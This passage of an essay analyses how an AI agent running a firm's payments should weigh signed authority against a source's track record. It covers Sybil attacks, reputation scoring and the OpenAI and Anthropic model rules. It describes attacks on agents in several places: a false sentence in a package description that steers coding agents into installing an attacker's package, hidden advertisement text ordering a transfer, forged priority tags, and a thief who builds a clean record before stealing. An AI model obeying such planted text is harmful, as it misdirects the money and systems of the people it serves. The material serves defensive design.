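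Friedman and Resnick's main result is that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which established players cheat newcomers. Established players must expect to gain more in future than newcomers do, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Cheating newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference, because the established player receives part of what the newcomer loses, whereas the whole gain from cooperating is lost when both sides cheat.

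The theorem justifies only the minimum amount of distrust, and only where nobody has any other way to check a newcomer. In practice, newcomers often face something milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of *Magic* cards who expected the trader without a reputation to send first.

Suppose a cheat gains 5 more from a betrayal than from an honest deal, and everyone recognises his name afterwards. A new name must then cost about 5 to deter him. If victims notice only half of all betrayals, he commits two per name on average, so the price must rise to 10. An honest newcomer pays the same price. If she makes 1 on each deal and a name costs 5, her first five deals only recover the price, and someone who wants to make only three deals will never join.

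*The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which successful strategies spread. Players who help only those with good records can defeat whitewashers if they rarely help strangers, but their reluctance leaves the whole population worse off.

### One party posing as many

A cheat can also use many names at once. Douceur (2002) points out in *The Sybil Attack* that a computer network can't guard against a faulty member by relying on several others if one party is secretly all of them. If Maya's agent asks any new haulier for three references, a thief can write all three himself. Douceur shows that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they coordinate.

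Reputation scores are meant to help here by giving little weight to people whom nobody respectable has dealt with. Cheng and Friedman asked in 2005 which scoring methods can do this, and Loiseau's university lecture *Network Economics* (2016) sets out the results. A symmetric method scores people only by the pattern of ratings, not by who they are. No such method can stop an attacker from raising his rank by inventing identities.

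To see why, suppose a thief ranks below Tomas. The thief invents a copy of the entire network, with a fake Maya, a fake Tomas and a fake Rosa who have rated each other exactly as the real ones did. The two patterns of ratings are identical, so a symmetric method must give the fake Tomas the same score as the real one. The thief controls the fake Tomas, so he now ranks as high as the real Tomas. According to Loiseau, symmetric methods remain vulnerable even if the attacker can add only one identity.

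The solution is to measure everyone's reputation from starting points chosen in advance. If scores start from the real Maya, the copied network gets no reputation, because no genuine dealings connect her to it.

Starting points are necessary, but they don't always stop people from raising their scores with fake accounts. In the earlier EigenTrust example, where scores started from Maya, Rosa scored 0.083. If she invents one account, and the two of them rate only each other, her score rises to 0.095 and the fake account gets another 0.048. Tomas falls from 0.333 to 0.286. Rosa gains without doing any more work because she no longer passes her score back to Tomas.

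Methods based on maximum flow, which measure how much trust can reach a person from the starting point, resist this better because no invented identity can score higher than the attacker could alone. An attacker can still overtake a rival by cutting off the trust he would have passed on to that rival. PathRank, which ranks people by their shortest route from the starting point, prevents this too, since anyone whose shortest route runs through the attacker already ranks below him.

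But an attacker who cannot raise his best score may still gain from having many scores. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that the total of those scores matters too. Suppose trust worth 100 can flow from Maya to a thief, and he links ten invented suppliers to himself. If the agent measures trust in each supplier separately, each also gets up to 100. If it then pays each a deposit of 100, the firm loses 1,000. AgentValve avoids this because every payment uses up capacity along its route.

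This puts honest strangers at a disadvantage. Iftode's draft scoring rules for TrustChain give a score of 1 to the chosen starting nodes and 0 to anyone whom trust cannot reach from them. A small group of honest firms that trade only with each other may score very low. If nobody chooses starting nodes, the score depends only on whether a participant's chain of records is intact. An empty chain counts as perfectly intact, so a name created a minute ago would score 1. The draft therefore reserves that mode for closed systems that have already checked every member.

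Whoever chooses the starting points therefore decides who counts as an insider. If Maya picks her three oldest suppliers, their friends will find it easy to do business with her firm, but a better haulier from another town who knows none of them will be indistinguishable from a fake one.

### Fake feedback in agent registries

In the public registries built on ERC-8004, names are nearly free and nobody has chosen starting points, so owners can get round the ban on reviewing their own agents by opening another account. To look for coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first put money into each reviewing account and flagged accounts that led back to a common funder. Their figures are percentages and cover the period up to 13 May 2026.

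| Blockchain | Flagged reviewers | Flagged feedback | Rated agents with no other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5 | 41.4 | 15.8 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2 | 96.3 | 77.9 |
| Base | 90.6 | 92.6 | 86.8 |

A common funder is evidence of coordination but does not prove that the reviews are false, because a company that paid for its testers' accounts would trigger the flag too. Still, the largest groups behaved like automated programs, giving the same few marks and labels to one agent after another. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so about 45 accounts wrote nearly all of its feedback.

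Faking a review costs very little. Among agents with marks out of 100, one extra top mark was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. On Base, that mark costs about $0.0027, and the median agent there had received about $0.70 in payments. A developer could buy three glowing reviews for a worthless agent for less than a cent. An honest new agent with three genuine ones would look the same, so a careful client has to ignore both. Honest newcomers then can't use a few good early reviews to stand out, even if nobody believes the fake ones.

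### Who gets turned away

Lena has an advantage over a new supplier, because Maya's delegation lets her order payments on her first day. A thief can create a thousand accountants for free, each with a genuine key, but none of them will have Maya's permission to pay anyone. So when the agent checks authority, it has no reason to distrust a name just because it is new.

If the agent also checks orders against past behaviour and questions anything without precedent, it will still question almost everything Lena does in her first week. Maya can reduce this by listing in the delegation the payees and kinds of payment she expects. The agent can then check Lena's orders against that list without waiting for her to build a history.

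Signatures may be an obstacle for Rosa, the haulier. She wants the agent to read her quotation and, if she gets the work, her invoice, but she doesn't want authority over the firm's money. If the agent accepts mail only from senders with a certificate from a recognised issuer, and she runs her business from a free email account, it won't read either document. Hu and Rong value credentials because they let strangers establish themselves quickly, but warn that a small set of issuers becomes a choke point and that a simple badge is weak evidence of someone's competence. Maya can avoid most of the problem by applying the strict check only to instructions. Reading an unsigned quotation commits the firm to nothing, provided that the agent treats the text as information.

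Outside contributors to open-source software have recently faced a similar barrier. Newcomers could traditionally send a change to almost any public project, and the maintainers would look at it. The effort of understanding the code kept most unqualified people away, according to a developer quoted in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*, a software forum post. AI tools removed the need for that effort by letting anyone produce a plausible but poor change in minutes. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the effort had been the newcomers' dues, and unlike most dues, it also taught them about the code.

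*Vouch* (Willison, February 2026) describes Mitchell Hashimoto's answer, a system of the same name. People can't contribute to a project that uses it until someone vouches for them, and the project can also "denounce" someone to block them. According to Vouch's documentation, a project on the code-hosting site GitHub can automatically close changes proposed by people without a vouch, while collaborators who can already edit the code are exempt. Each project sets its own policy. Collaborators can vouch for someone in a comment on a discussion, so an outsider may be able to earn a vouch by talking to them before sending any code. This is easier for someone confident and fluent in the project's language than for a shy programmer with a good fix.

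Projects can also share their lists, so that someone whom one project trusts may gain acceptance in another, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains. This spares good contributors from starting again, but it also spreads one project's mistakes. In *Show HN*, a post on a programmers' forum, rosslazer presents an index that combines the lists and gives more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next planned step was to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically. Years of careful work on an obscure library could then count for less than a short acquaintance with someone at a famous project. Vouch also would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose useful patches to XZ Utils would have earned a vouch from almost anyone.

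An agent from an unknown developer can fail a check even when the person using it is a legitimate customer. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes that a service check who operates an agent, what its user permitted and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. In the diagram of the process, the rule for the operator check is "No signature, no entry." But Loosemore expects many agents to carry no credential. Some will work through the user's own browser or phone, where the service may be unable to tell them from the customer.

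A strict rule therefore refuses an agent that openly declares itself but comes from a small developer without a recognised signature, while admitting one that clicks through the customer's logged-in browser. Loosemore suggests that people might ask an agent, for example, to challenge a parking fine or apply for special educational support for a child. Some of them will have turned to an agent because they found the forms too hard, so refusing the agent may also deny them the service.

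Loosemore proposes putting controls on the actions of agents without credentials. The service can cap the amount, ask the person to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. The service pays for most of this, while the newcomer spends a little extra time.

### Who pays for each remedy

An entry fee is the simplest remedy, but it makes honest newcomers pay because others are dishonest. It also burdens the poor much more than the rich. Friedman and Resnick consider a system where people stay for ten rounds on average and rich players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as keenly as poor ones. Cheating is worth an extra 1 per round to a player, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich. A poor player who expects to gain about 10 in total will stay away. A fee low enough for the poor to join would not deter the rich from cheating.

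If the operator shares the fee among existing members, people who plan a short stay lose out, and some members will stay just to collect a share. If the operator keeps it, newcomers bear the full cost. Some systems require effort instead of money. Traupman mentions schemes that require computing work or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy only for humans. This effort is wasted because, unlike a fee, it goes to nobody.

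With a deposit, an honest newcomer gets the money back. If Rosa leaves 500 with a third party for three months, and borrowing that sum would cost her 10 per cent a year, the deposit costs her 12.50. An equally strong entry fee would cost her 500. She still needs to have the 500, and Hu and Rong note that such stakes may favour wealthy agents. Somebody must also decide when she forfeits the deposit. A plain fee needs no judge, which Friedman and Resnick count as its advantage. If Maya's firm held the money and judged its own complaints, it could keep the deposit unfairly, and Rosa would be the one taking the greater risk.

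Sponsorship moves the risk to someone who already has a good reputation. Tomas could promise to cover the firm's loss if Rosa failed to deliver. He knows her work, so he can judge the risk better than the agent can, and she needs no savings. But he will be careful about whom he sponsors, especially if the penalty is severe. Under Iftode's draft, a participant who delegates to someone else loses their entire trust score if the delegate is caught signing two conflicting records. Few people would take that risk for a stranger, so sponsorship helps only newcomers who know someone already trusted.

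Small first tasks split the losses from distrust more evenly between the firm and the newcomer. The firm gives Rosa one low-value delivery, risks little, and learns something about her work. She earns less than she could, but she is paid for useful work. In Friedman and Resnick's model, starting small is less efficient than dues because both sides lose the gain from larger dealings. A real firm may find that loss worth accepting because it learns about Rosa's skill, which the model leaves out, as well as her honesty.

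The limit on a first task must account for Sybil attacks. If the agent allows each new supplier a deposit of 50, a thief with twenty names can take 1,000. Maya could cap the firm's loss by limiting deposits for all new suppliers together to 200 a month, but four fake suppliers could then use up the allowance and the agent would have to turn Rosa away. Paying newcomers only after delivery, as the card traders did, would be safer. Rosa would then have to pay for her own fuel and trust the firm to settle the bill, which is easier if the first job is small.

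One-per-person credentials address the cause of the problem, because they stop a cheat from discarding one name and taking another. Friedman and Resnick propose a version that also protects privacy, which they explain using an envelope lined with carbon paper. A user writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has never asked for a name before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature on to the letter. She then has a certified name that the issuer can't connect to her. In the electronic version, the name is a public key, and she hides it by multiplying it by a random number before the issuer signs it. She should wait before using the name, because the issuer could otherwise guess that the next new name to appear is hers.

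A user can get one permanent name for each kind of activity, so her record in a patients' support group needn't be visible on a chess site. Punishments can also be short, because nobody can escape them by starting again under a new name. In the model with permanent names, a player who cheats by mistake suffers one bad round and then recovers.

The main burdens fall on the issuer and on people who can't prove who they are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees with Douceur that only certification can stop these attacks completely, but notes that he gives no way to ensure each person gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials. People who have no use for their credentials could sell them. A company can often set up another company, so the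 rule would restrain Rosa, a sole trader, more than a group with ten subsidiaries.

People may also have little real choice about taking such credentials. Friedman and Resnick's model lets people choose between an ordinary name and one limited to one per person. In their solution, everyone cheats anyone with an ordinary name, because declining the credential suggests a plan to misbehave, and so everyone takes the credential. Anyone who couldn't get one, or had an innocent reason for not wanting one, would be treated as a cheat.

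## Whether history should change what an agent obeys

Counting history has a price. It gives patient thieves a reason to earn a good record, and it makes honest strangers pay for not having one. Maya might accept that price if a good record could justify an instruction that no delegation covers. There is a simple argument that it can:

1. An instruction deserves compliance so far as complying serves the agent's principals.
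2. A source's past conduct is evidence of whether complying will serve them.
3. An agent should use the evidence it has.

If all this is true, the agent should be more willing to pay a deposit to Tomas than to a stranger, whether or not Maya has said anything about deposits.

### Testing the argument for history

The opening premise wrongly equates good advice with an order. Suppose Tomas writes that paper prices will rise by a fifth next month and that the firm should buy forty boxes now. He is probably right, so buying the paper would help Maya. The agent has a good reason to show her his message, or to buy the paper itself if restocking is already its job. It would have the same reason if it had read the forecast in a newspaper, which has no authority to order paper for the firm. If Maya decides against buying, the agent should not buy the paper, even if Tomas's forecast is better than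 hers.

The claim about evidence is sound as long as people behave the same way whatever is at stake. A buyer might have 100 new suppliers, of whom 79 always deliver, 20 are careless and deliver properly four times in five, and one is a thief who behaves perfectly until there is a deposit to steal. After 18 dealings each, the suppliers with spotless records will be the 79 reliable ones, the thief and an average of 0.36 careless ones. Choosing only suppliers with spotless records therefore excludes nearly all the careless ones but raises the thief's share of the group from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

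An agent's habits affect the evidence it will get, so using all the evidence may be less sensible than it sounds. If thieves learn that 18 clean dealings earn a deposit, more of them will build such a record. With five thieves instead of one, they make up 5.9 per cent of the spotless records. Each decision to rely on a record may look reasonable by itself, but the habit makes records less reliable. The website that helped coding agents five times before attacking them exploited such a habit. Courts sometimes exclude reliable evidence on similar grounds, because admitting it would reward the police for obtaining it illegally.

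This objection applies only when a good record benefits the person who built it. If the agent uses Maya's past orders to notice that today's order is unusual, a thief gains nothing by having behaved well.

### Raz on authority

The best philosophical support for the relational view comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would better follow the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons independently. The directive then replaces the reasons it reflects. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator can't reopen it afterwards by repeating points the arbitrator has already weighed.

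The agent's reasons for buying paper come from Maya's interests. Suppose it orders too much when it decides alone and the right amount when it follows Tomas's instructions. The thesis then seems to give Tomas authority over its paper orders. This authority would be narrow, since Tomas's knowledge of paper would give him no say over wages. Raz likewise accepts that a government might have authority over most people on drug safety but not over an expert pharmacologist. But on paper orders, Tomas's authority would rest on the kind of evidence that a long record provides.

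The reply is that ownership and consent give a person authority whether or not she is right. The money belongs to Maya, and she is free to spend it badly. Stephen Darwall makes the related objection in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that a financial expert does not gain authority over someone just because that person would save better for retirement by doing what the expert says. The expert may say that it was foolish to ignore the advice, but has no standing to complain of disobedience.

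Raz can partly accommodate this. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he adds the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. It matters a great deal that Maya herself decides who may draw on her account, even if someone else would choose better. In Raz's example, the arbitrator has authority because both parties agreed to accept the decision, and Tomas has no such agreement with Maya.

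Someone who thinks history should count might answer that Maya consented to the agent using its judgement, since she put it in charge of her accounts and presumably wants it to do so. That is true within the limits she set. If she lets the agent spend 300 a month on supplies as it sees fit, it may use that discretion to follow Tomas's advice about paper every time. His record is a reason to listen to him, but it doesn't authorize the agent to spend more than 300.

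### The case for explicit grants alone

The opposing view is that an agent should act only on explicit grants, because people can predict, audit and revoke them. Maya can read her list of delegations and know what each person can make the agent do tomorrow. If the agent also acted on records, she would have to know every past dealing and guess how each would affect what the agent does. When a payment goes wrong, a signed order and a delegation show who asked for it and who allowed it. If the agent paid because the requester "had always been reliable", nobody made the decision to allow it. Maya can also cancel a delegation in a minute, whereas a record of two good years would keep influencing the agent unless she deleted it, which she will not want to do because she needs it to settle arguments about old invoices.

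One objection is that a thief who steals the key can use a grant just as well as the key's owner can. Requiring more signatures raises the number of signers a thief must compromise (the authority cut), but a firm with one owner may have nobody else suitable to sign.

Principals also make mistakes. Maya orders a payment of 4,000 for a bill that the firm paid last week. She has full authority and nobody has deceived her, but the agent should mention the earlier payment before paying again. This uses the bill's history and requires no opinion of Maya. Someone who believes in explicit grants can easily accept it, since the agent will still pay if she insists.

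Ordinary work delegated informally is harder to handle. Maya writes, "Sort out the new desks with Tomas," and goes into a meeting. May the agent accept the delivery date Tomas proposes, a cheaper desk, or his request for a deposit? Nobody writes all of this down in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, says a model working as an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave open while controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare such a model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, and the agreement can be implicit.

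To work out what Maya implied, the agent has to look at how she has handled such jobs before. Her message probably covers the delivery date if she has let Tomas choose dates for two years, but it doesn't cover a deposit if she has argued with him over every one. I think any usable version of the explicit-grants view has to let the agent use this history.

As with ostensible authority in law, Maya's conduct is what matters. Tomas could still exploit it by getting her to approve three small deposits without looking on busy afternoons, then telling the agent that deposits are normal. One approval she gave after reading the details is better evidence of what she wants than those three.

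### Four rules and four messages

An agent could follow any of these rules:

- Grants only: history never counts.
- Earned authority: a good enough record can authorise an action that nobody has granted.
- Downgrade only: history can make the agent trust a source less, but never more.
- Graded scrutiny: authority sets the limit on what a source may order, and history decides how closely the agent checks orders within that limit.

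Suppose the agent receives four messages. Tomas asks for a deposit of 500 on an order that Maya has not placed. Lena gives her first instruction, which is to pay 1,500 to a new payee. Somebody using Maya's key tells the agent to transfer 9,000 to a foreign account at three in the morning. A stranger writes that water is coming through the storeroom ceiling and asks the agent to pay an emergency plumber 300.

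| Rule | Tomas's deposit | Lena's first order | Maya's odd order | Stranger's emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only | Refers it to Maya | Pays | Pays | Alerts Maya, pays nothing |
| Earned authority | Pays | Pays | Pays | Alerts Maya, pays nothing |
| Downgrade only | Refers it to Maya | Pays | Calls Maya first | Alerts Maya, pays nothing |
| Graded scrutiny | Refers it to Maya | Checks, then pays | Calls Maya first | Alerts Maya, pays nothing |

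Earned authority is the only policy under which Tomas gets his money without anyone calling Maya. That spares her a phone call if he is honest, but if he isn't, she loses 500 under a policy she never chose.

The two middle positions on history treat Lena's order differently. Under the downgrade-only position, her lack of a record doesn't count against her, so she starts with full trust and the agent pays the bill at once. Under graded scrutiny, the agent first looks for the bill in the ledger and may phone Maya. Lena's order is delayed because she is new, but she keeps her authority to give it.

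The night transfer is the worst case for the grants-only approach. Maya could reduce the danger with a fixed condition, such as requiring a call before any payment above 5,000 to a new payee. The agent could apply this condition without assessing her habits, but it would miss a theft of 4,900, even if the payment was very unlike her usual ones.

The stranger gets the same treatment under all four rules, because she has neither authority nor a record. But if the agent ignored everyone without authority, the stock would get wet. It can believe her enough to alert Maya without obeying her, and it should alert only Maya, since an agent in Shapira and colleagues' study spread an invented emergency to its whole mailing list. If Maya wants the agent to act when she is out of reach, she can authorise urgent repairs in advance, up to 300, by a plumber she has chosen. After a false alarm, she would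 then pay for one unnecessary visit. Under earned authority, the agent could pay a plumber because of the same message from Tomas, even without that permission, and Tomas could choose the plumber.

### Blackening someone's record

A downgrade-only rule stops anyone from gaining authority by behaving well, but it lets an attacker take authority away from somebody else. Suppose a thief who can't get Lena's key sends forty payment orders in her name with bad signatures. If the agent counts these against her, it will stop acting on her real orders and the wages will go unpaid. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, since anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out. After a week of blocked wages, Maya might well tell the agent to stop checking Lena's orders altogether, and the thief's forged orders could then go through.

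The agent can avoid most of this by adding an order to Lena's record only if her key signed it. The forty forgeries are then evidence that somebody is attacking her. A poor record should lead to a phone call, never to outright refusal, and Maya should be able to clear it. With these changes, the rule is close to graded scrutiny.

Complaints from other people need a different safeguard. If a rival of Tomas writes that his firm is about to close, the message may be authentic and contain no instruction, yet Tomas could lose business because of it. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied this kind of claim in the registries from which coding agents choose software packages. They say a speaker has standing on a subject if their verified identity entitles them to make assertions about it. A publisher may describe its own package, but has no standing to say that a competitor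 has stopped maintaining theirs. The registry records who published each package, so a program can check standing without knowing whether the claim is true.

Their attack is a single false sentence. In one example, the attacker describes a package as the maintained successor to a rival whose development has supposedly stopped. The agent installs it, even though the rival's latest release is fourteen months newer and the rival has 69 times as many weekly downloads. Across 72 such pairs from four registries, the undefended agent chose the attacker's package every time. When the attacker's entry carried a valid signature, the agent chose it 69 times, and in half the replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature shows only who published the description.

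Telling the agent who was speaking did not help either. When the researchers rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, the attack succeeded all 72 times. The agent repeated the attribution, then reasoned from the claim as if it were a fact. With the most elaborate labelling the researchers could build, only 4.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but that labelling disturbed honest choices more than deleting the sentence did.

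Enforcing standing outside the model worked much better. When the check was used to decide which entries to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections. On thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7 per cent of decisions, with rates from none to almost all depending on the model. Deleting the offending sentences reduced the overall rate to 10.3 per cent. Louck and colleagues also explain why twelve published defences miss the attack. Those defences check whether the text came from a proper channel, how far it moved the decision, or whether the action serves the user's goal. The false sentence passes because the channel is proper, product descriptions are meant to influence the choice, and the user asked for a package.

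Standing depends on who is speaking and what they are speaking about, so ten years of honesty would not entitle a publisher to speak about a rival. At Maya's firm, the rule would keep the rival's complaint out of Tomas's record, and Tomas would have no standing to report that Maya has approved his deposit. He could exaggerate his own stock, though, because Louck and colleagues' check accepts claims that speakers make about themselves. The rule also suits some of the agent's work badly, because the stranger has no standing to speak about Maya's storeroom and a junior clerk has none to say that Lena takes bribes, yet Maya would want to hear both reports. The agent can pass such reports to her and leave its own records unchanged until she has looked into them.

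### How much checking an order deserves

Graded scrutiny needs a way to decide when to check. Let *r* be the chance that an order is sound, *L* the loss if it is not, and *C* the cost of checking. The agent acts without a check if the source has authority for the action and

(1 − *r*)*L* < *C*.

The left side is the expected loss from going ahead. With *r* = 0.95 and *C* = 200, an order that could cause a loss of 1,000 has an expected loss of 50, so the agent goes ahead. An order that could cause a loss of 10,000 has an expected loss of 500, so the agent checks. It checks when the possible loss exceeds *C*/(1 − *r*), which is 4,000 here.

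Tomas's deposit shows why the agent has to check authority first. His score is 0.95 and the possible loss is 500, so the expected loss is only 25 and the deposit would easily pass. But Tomas has no authority to order a payment, so the agent never calculates the expected loss.

Lena starts at 0.5 under the beta estimate, so her order for 1,500 has an expected loss of 750 and the agent checks it. That score is unfairly low for someone Maya chose to appoint, and Maya could set a higher starting score. At 0.9, the dividing line for checks is 2,000, so the agent would check nothing below the limit of Lena's delegation.

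If, as assumed earlier, Maya gives 40 genuine but unusual orders in ten years and a thief gives one, the chance that an unusual order is the theft is 1 in 41. The night transfer of 9,000 therefore has an expected loss of about 220. This is just enough to justify a check costing 200, and a phone call costs far less. Cheap checks reduce the agent's dependence on history. If a call costs 5, it is worth calling even a source with a score of 0.95 when more than 100 is at stake.

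A thief can exploit this formula. For a source with *s* good dealings and no bad ones, the beta estimate gives 1 − *r* = 1/(*s* + 2), so the dividing line is *C*(*s* + 2). Each good dealing therefore raises the amount that escapes checking by *C*, here 200. Somebody with the authority to give orders who can produce good dealings for less than 200 each may find it worthwhile to build a record and then steal an amount just under the line. The limit on the delegation stops this. Lena can never take more than 2,000 in one order, however long she waits, whereas Maya's own key has no limit unless she sets one.

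The agent must also add orders together. Ten orders of 1,000 have an expected loss of 50 each and would all pass if judged separately, although together they put 10,000 at risk. It should calculate *r* from orders of the same kind. Checks can also fail. If a call would expose only half of the bad orders, it saves half as much, and the dividing line in the example rises from 4,000 to 8,000. This is a reason to improve the checks on large payments, because an agent following the formula would otherwise just use a poor check less often.

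Shi and colleagues go further and make permission depend on trust. They argue that the permissions an agent receives at the start become unsafe if something it reads later corrupts its beliefs, which is a good reason to keep checking actions after they have been authorised. They also want systems to weight sources by reputation, because a fixed list of approved sources can't keep up with a market that already offers more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints. But they base permission on a ratio of trust to risk, with no separate test of authority, so a high enough ratio could make up for a missing permission.

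Their worked examples show how hard it is to set the numbers. In one, hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer 100. They score trust at 0.027 and risk at 1.0, and the system stops the transfer and asks the user because the ratio of trust to risk is below the threshold of 1.5. But trust is a product of factors that are each at most 1, so no transfer with a risk of 1.0 could reach 1.5, even one the user ordered personally. In another example, an agent on a phone taps the screen too fast while buying tickets and gets its user's accounts frozen. The risk is 0.9 and the threshold is 1.2, so even perfect trust would fall short, with a ratio of 1.11. A system with these settings would interrupt every payment, and its users would soon learn to click "proceed".

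### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) sets out the document's five levels of authority for instructions, which are, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override the Root level, while the Guideline level covers defaults that the context can displace. Being reliable doesn't move anyone up this ranking. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition, though the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties as a separate item.

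By default, tool output such as a supplier's email has no authority. But OpenAI explains that since October 2025 a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The agent could therefore follow Tomas's note to collect the desks from the back entrance. It could do the same for a supplier it had never dealt with, because the authority comes from Maya's wish to have the desks.

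The new edition also has a section on memory and other context. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and a request made once should not become a standing preference unless the user says so. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. An agent following that example would ask about Tomas's new account number, as it would under graded scrutiny.

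In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers it a mistake either to refuse or to place the order as if nothing had happened. Because of the earlier request, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, but the user keeps the authority to order the cake.

Large side effects need explicit and specific permission if they would burden the user well beyond what the request implies. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI has moved this principle from the Root level to the User level, where users can waive it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is open to that criticism, since almost any bookkeeper would ask about them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model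 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also assigns authority by role. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. If another agent without the power to approve something passes on an approval, such as "Maya says to go ahead with the deposit", Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved it, and confirm it before doing anything consequential.

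Conduct over time does matter under the constitution. Claude should treat the other agents it works with roughly as colleagues, starting with reasonable good faith and adjusting as it sees how they behave. Their behaviour affects how guarded Claude is with them, but good behaviour does not make them principals. Anthropic also expects to let its models do more on their own as its trust in them grows. In that case, a good record does lead to wider authority, but only because Anthropic, which is entitled to grant it, decides to.

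Claude should also apply less scrutiny to requests that it be more careful than to requests that would unlock something. This resembles "downgrade only", and it is sensible when the cautious course is harmless, but caution may do harm when an agent pays wages. A message in Maya's name asking it to stop all payments "to be safe" could do as much damage as a false order to pay, so the agent should confirm either request.

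Neither company's rules fully settle what the agent should do when Maya has approved the same deposit for Tomas three times and he now asks for a fourth. One approval doesn't create a standing permission, but three begin to look like a practice of Maya's. The agent can ask her whether she wants to allow such deposits from now on, and up to what amount. If she says yes, the agent can rely on that permission for the fifth request instead of on her past approvals.

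## Training agents to act on provenance

Even if Maya decides exactly what each person may ask of her agent, the model may not follow her rules. A tool gate will stop an unauthorised payment, but much of the agent's work, such as choosing which emails to answer and what to tell people, isn't checked by a gate. For that work, the model needs reliable information about who sent each message and what that person may tell it to do, and training to act on that information.

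### Passing the result of a check to the model

A language model can't verify a signature just by reading a message, because the check requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers. It also can't rely on the words "signature valid", which anyone can type. The software around the model therefore has to check the signature and give the model the result. For Lena's first order, the result might be that the key is hers, that she may order payments of up to 2,000 until the end of the year, and that she has no earlier dealings with the agent. These should be separate fields, because a single label such as "trusted" would mix her authority with her record.

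The result also has to reach the model in a form that a sender can't imitate. The simplest way to deliver it is a text label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, put a numbered tag around each instruction and tell the model that lower numbers take priority. They assume that a trusted party assigns the tags, and warn that an attacker could put a high-ranking tag on a malicious instruction. Maya's software could delete such tags from incoming mail, but it would probably miss a sentence claiming that the message has the highest rank.

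Models are also sensitive to how a label is written. When the researchers replaced the rank numbers with scores, so that the higher number took priority, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy on coding tasks. For five of the six models, changing the scores by up to three while keeping their order made a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, in at least 8 per cent of cases.

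Reserved tokens are harder to forge because the software can ensure that typed text never turns into one. Models already use them to mark where a system, user or tool message begins. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds new tokens for five levels of authority. Its first training stage uses about 10,000 examples to teach the model to recognise these tokens, and its second uses about 8,700 to teach it to obey the ranking.

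A model can disregard a mark of provenance even if nobody can forge it. Ye and colleagues measured this with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a test conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent inside user tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2 per cent where the probes found the least confusion about roles and 70 per cent where they found the most.

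Another option is to mark every token instead of only the ends of a message. *ASIDE* (2025) does this through the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. It uses an ordinary embedding *x* for tokens in instructions and a rotated version, *Rx*, for tokens in data. Because the rotation *R* is fixed, the model doesn't have to learn a second set of embeddings, which would double the parameters in that layer and require large amounts of text with every token labelled. Tomas can't undo the rotation by choosing his words, because the software applies it to whatever he writes.

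However, ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, and someone has to sort the text before the model reads it. Lena's email may contain both, with her order at the top and a supplier's bill pasted below. A label with only two values also can't express a limit of 2,000. The best design would probably use embeddings to separate outside text from instructions, and protected fields to record who sent a message and what they may order.

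### Training on conflicting instructions

Most training of this kind teaches an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of channels like the one Kariyappa and Suh use. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

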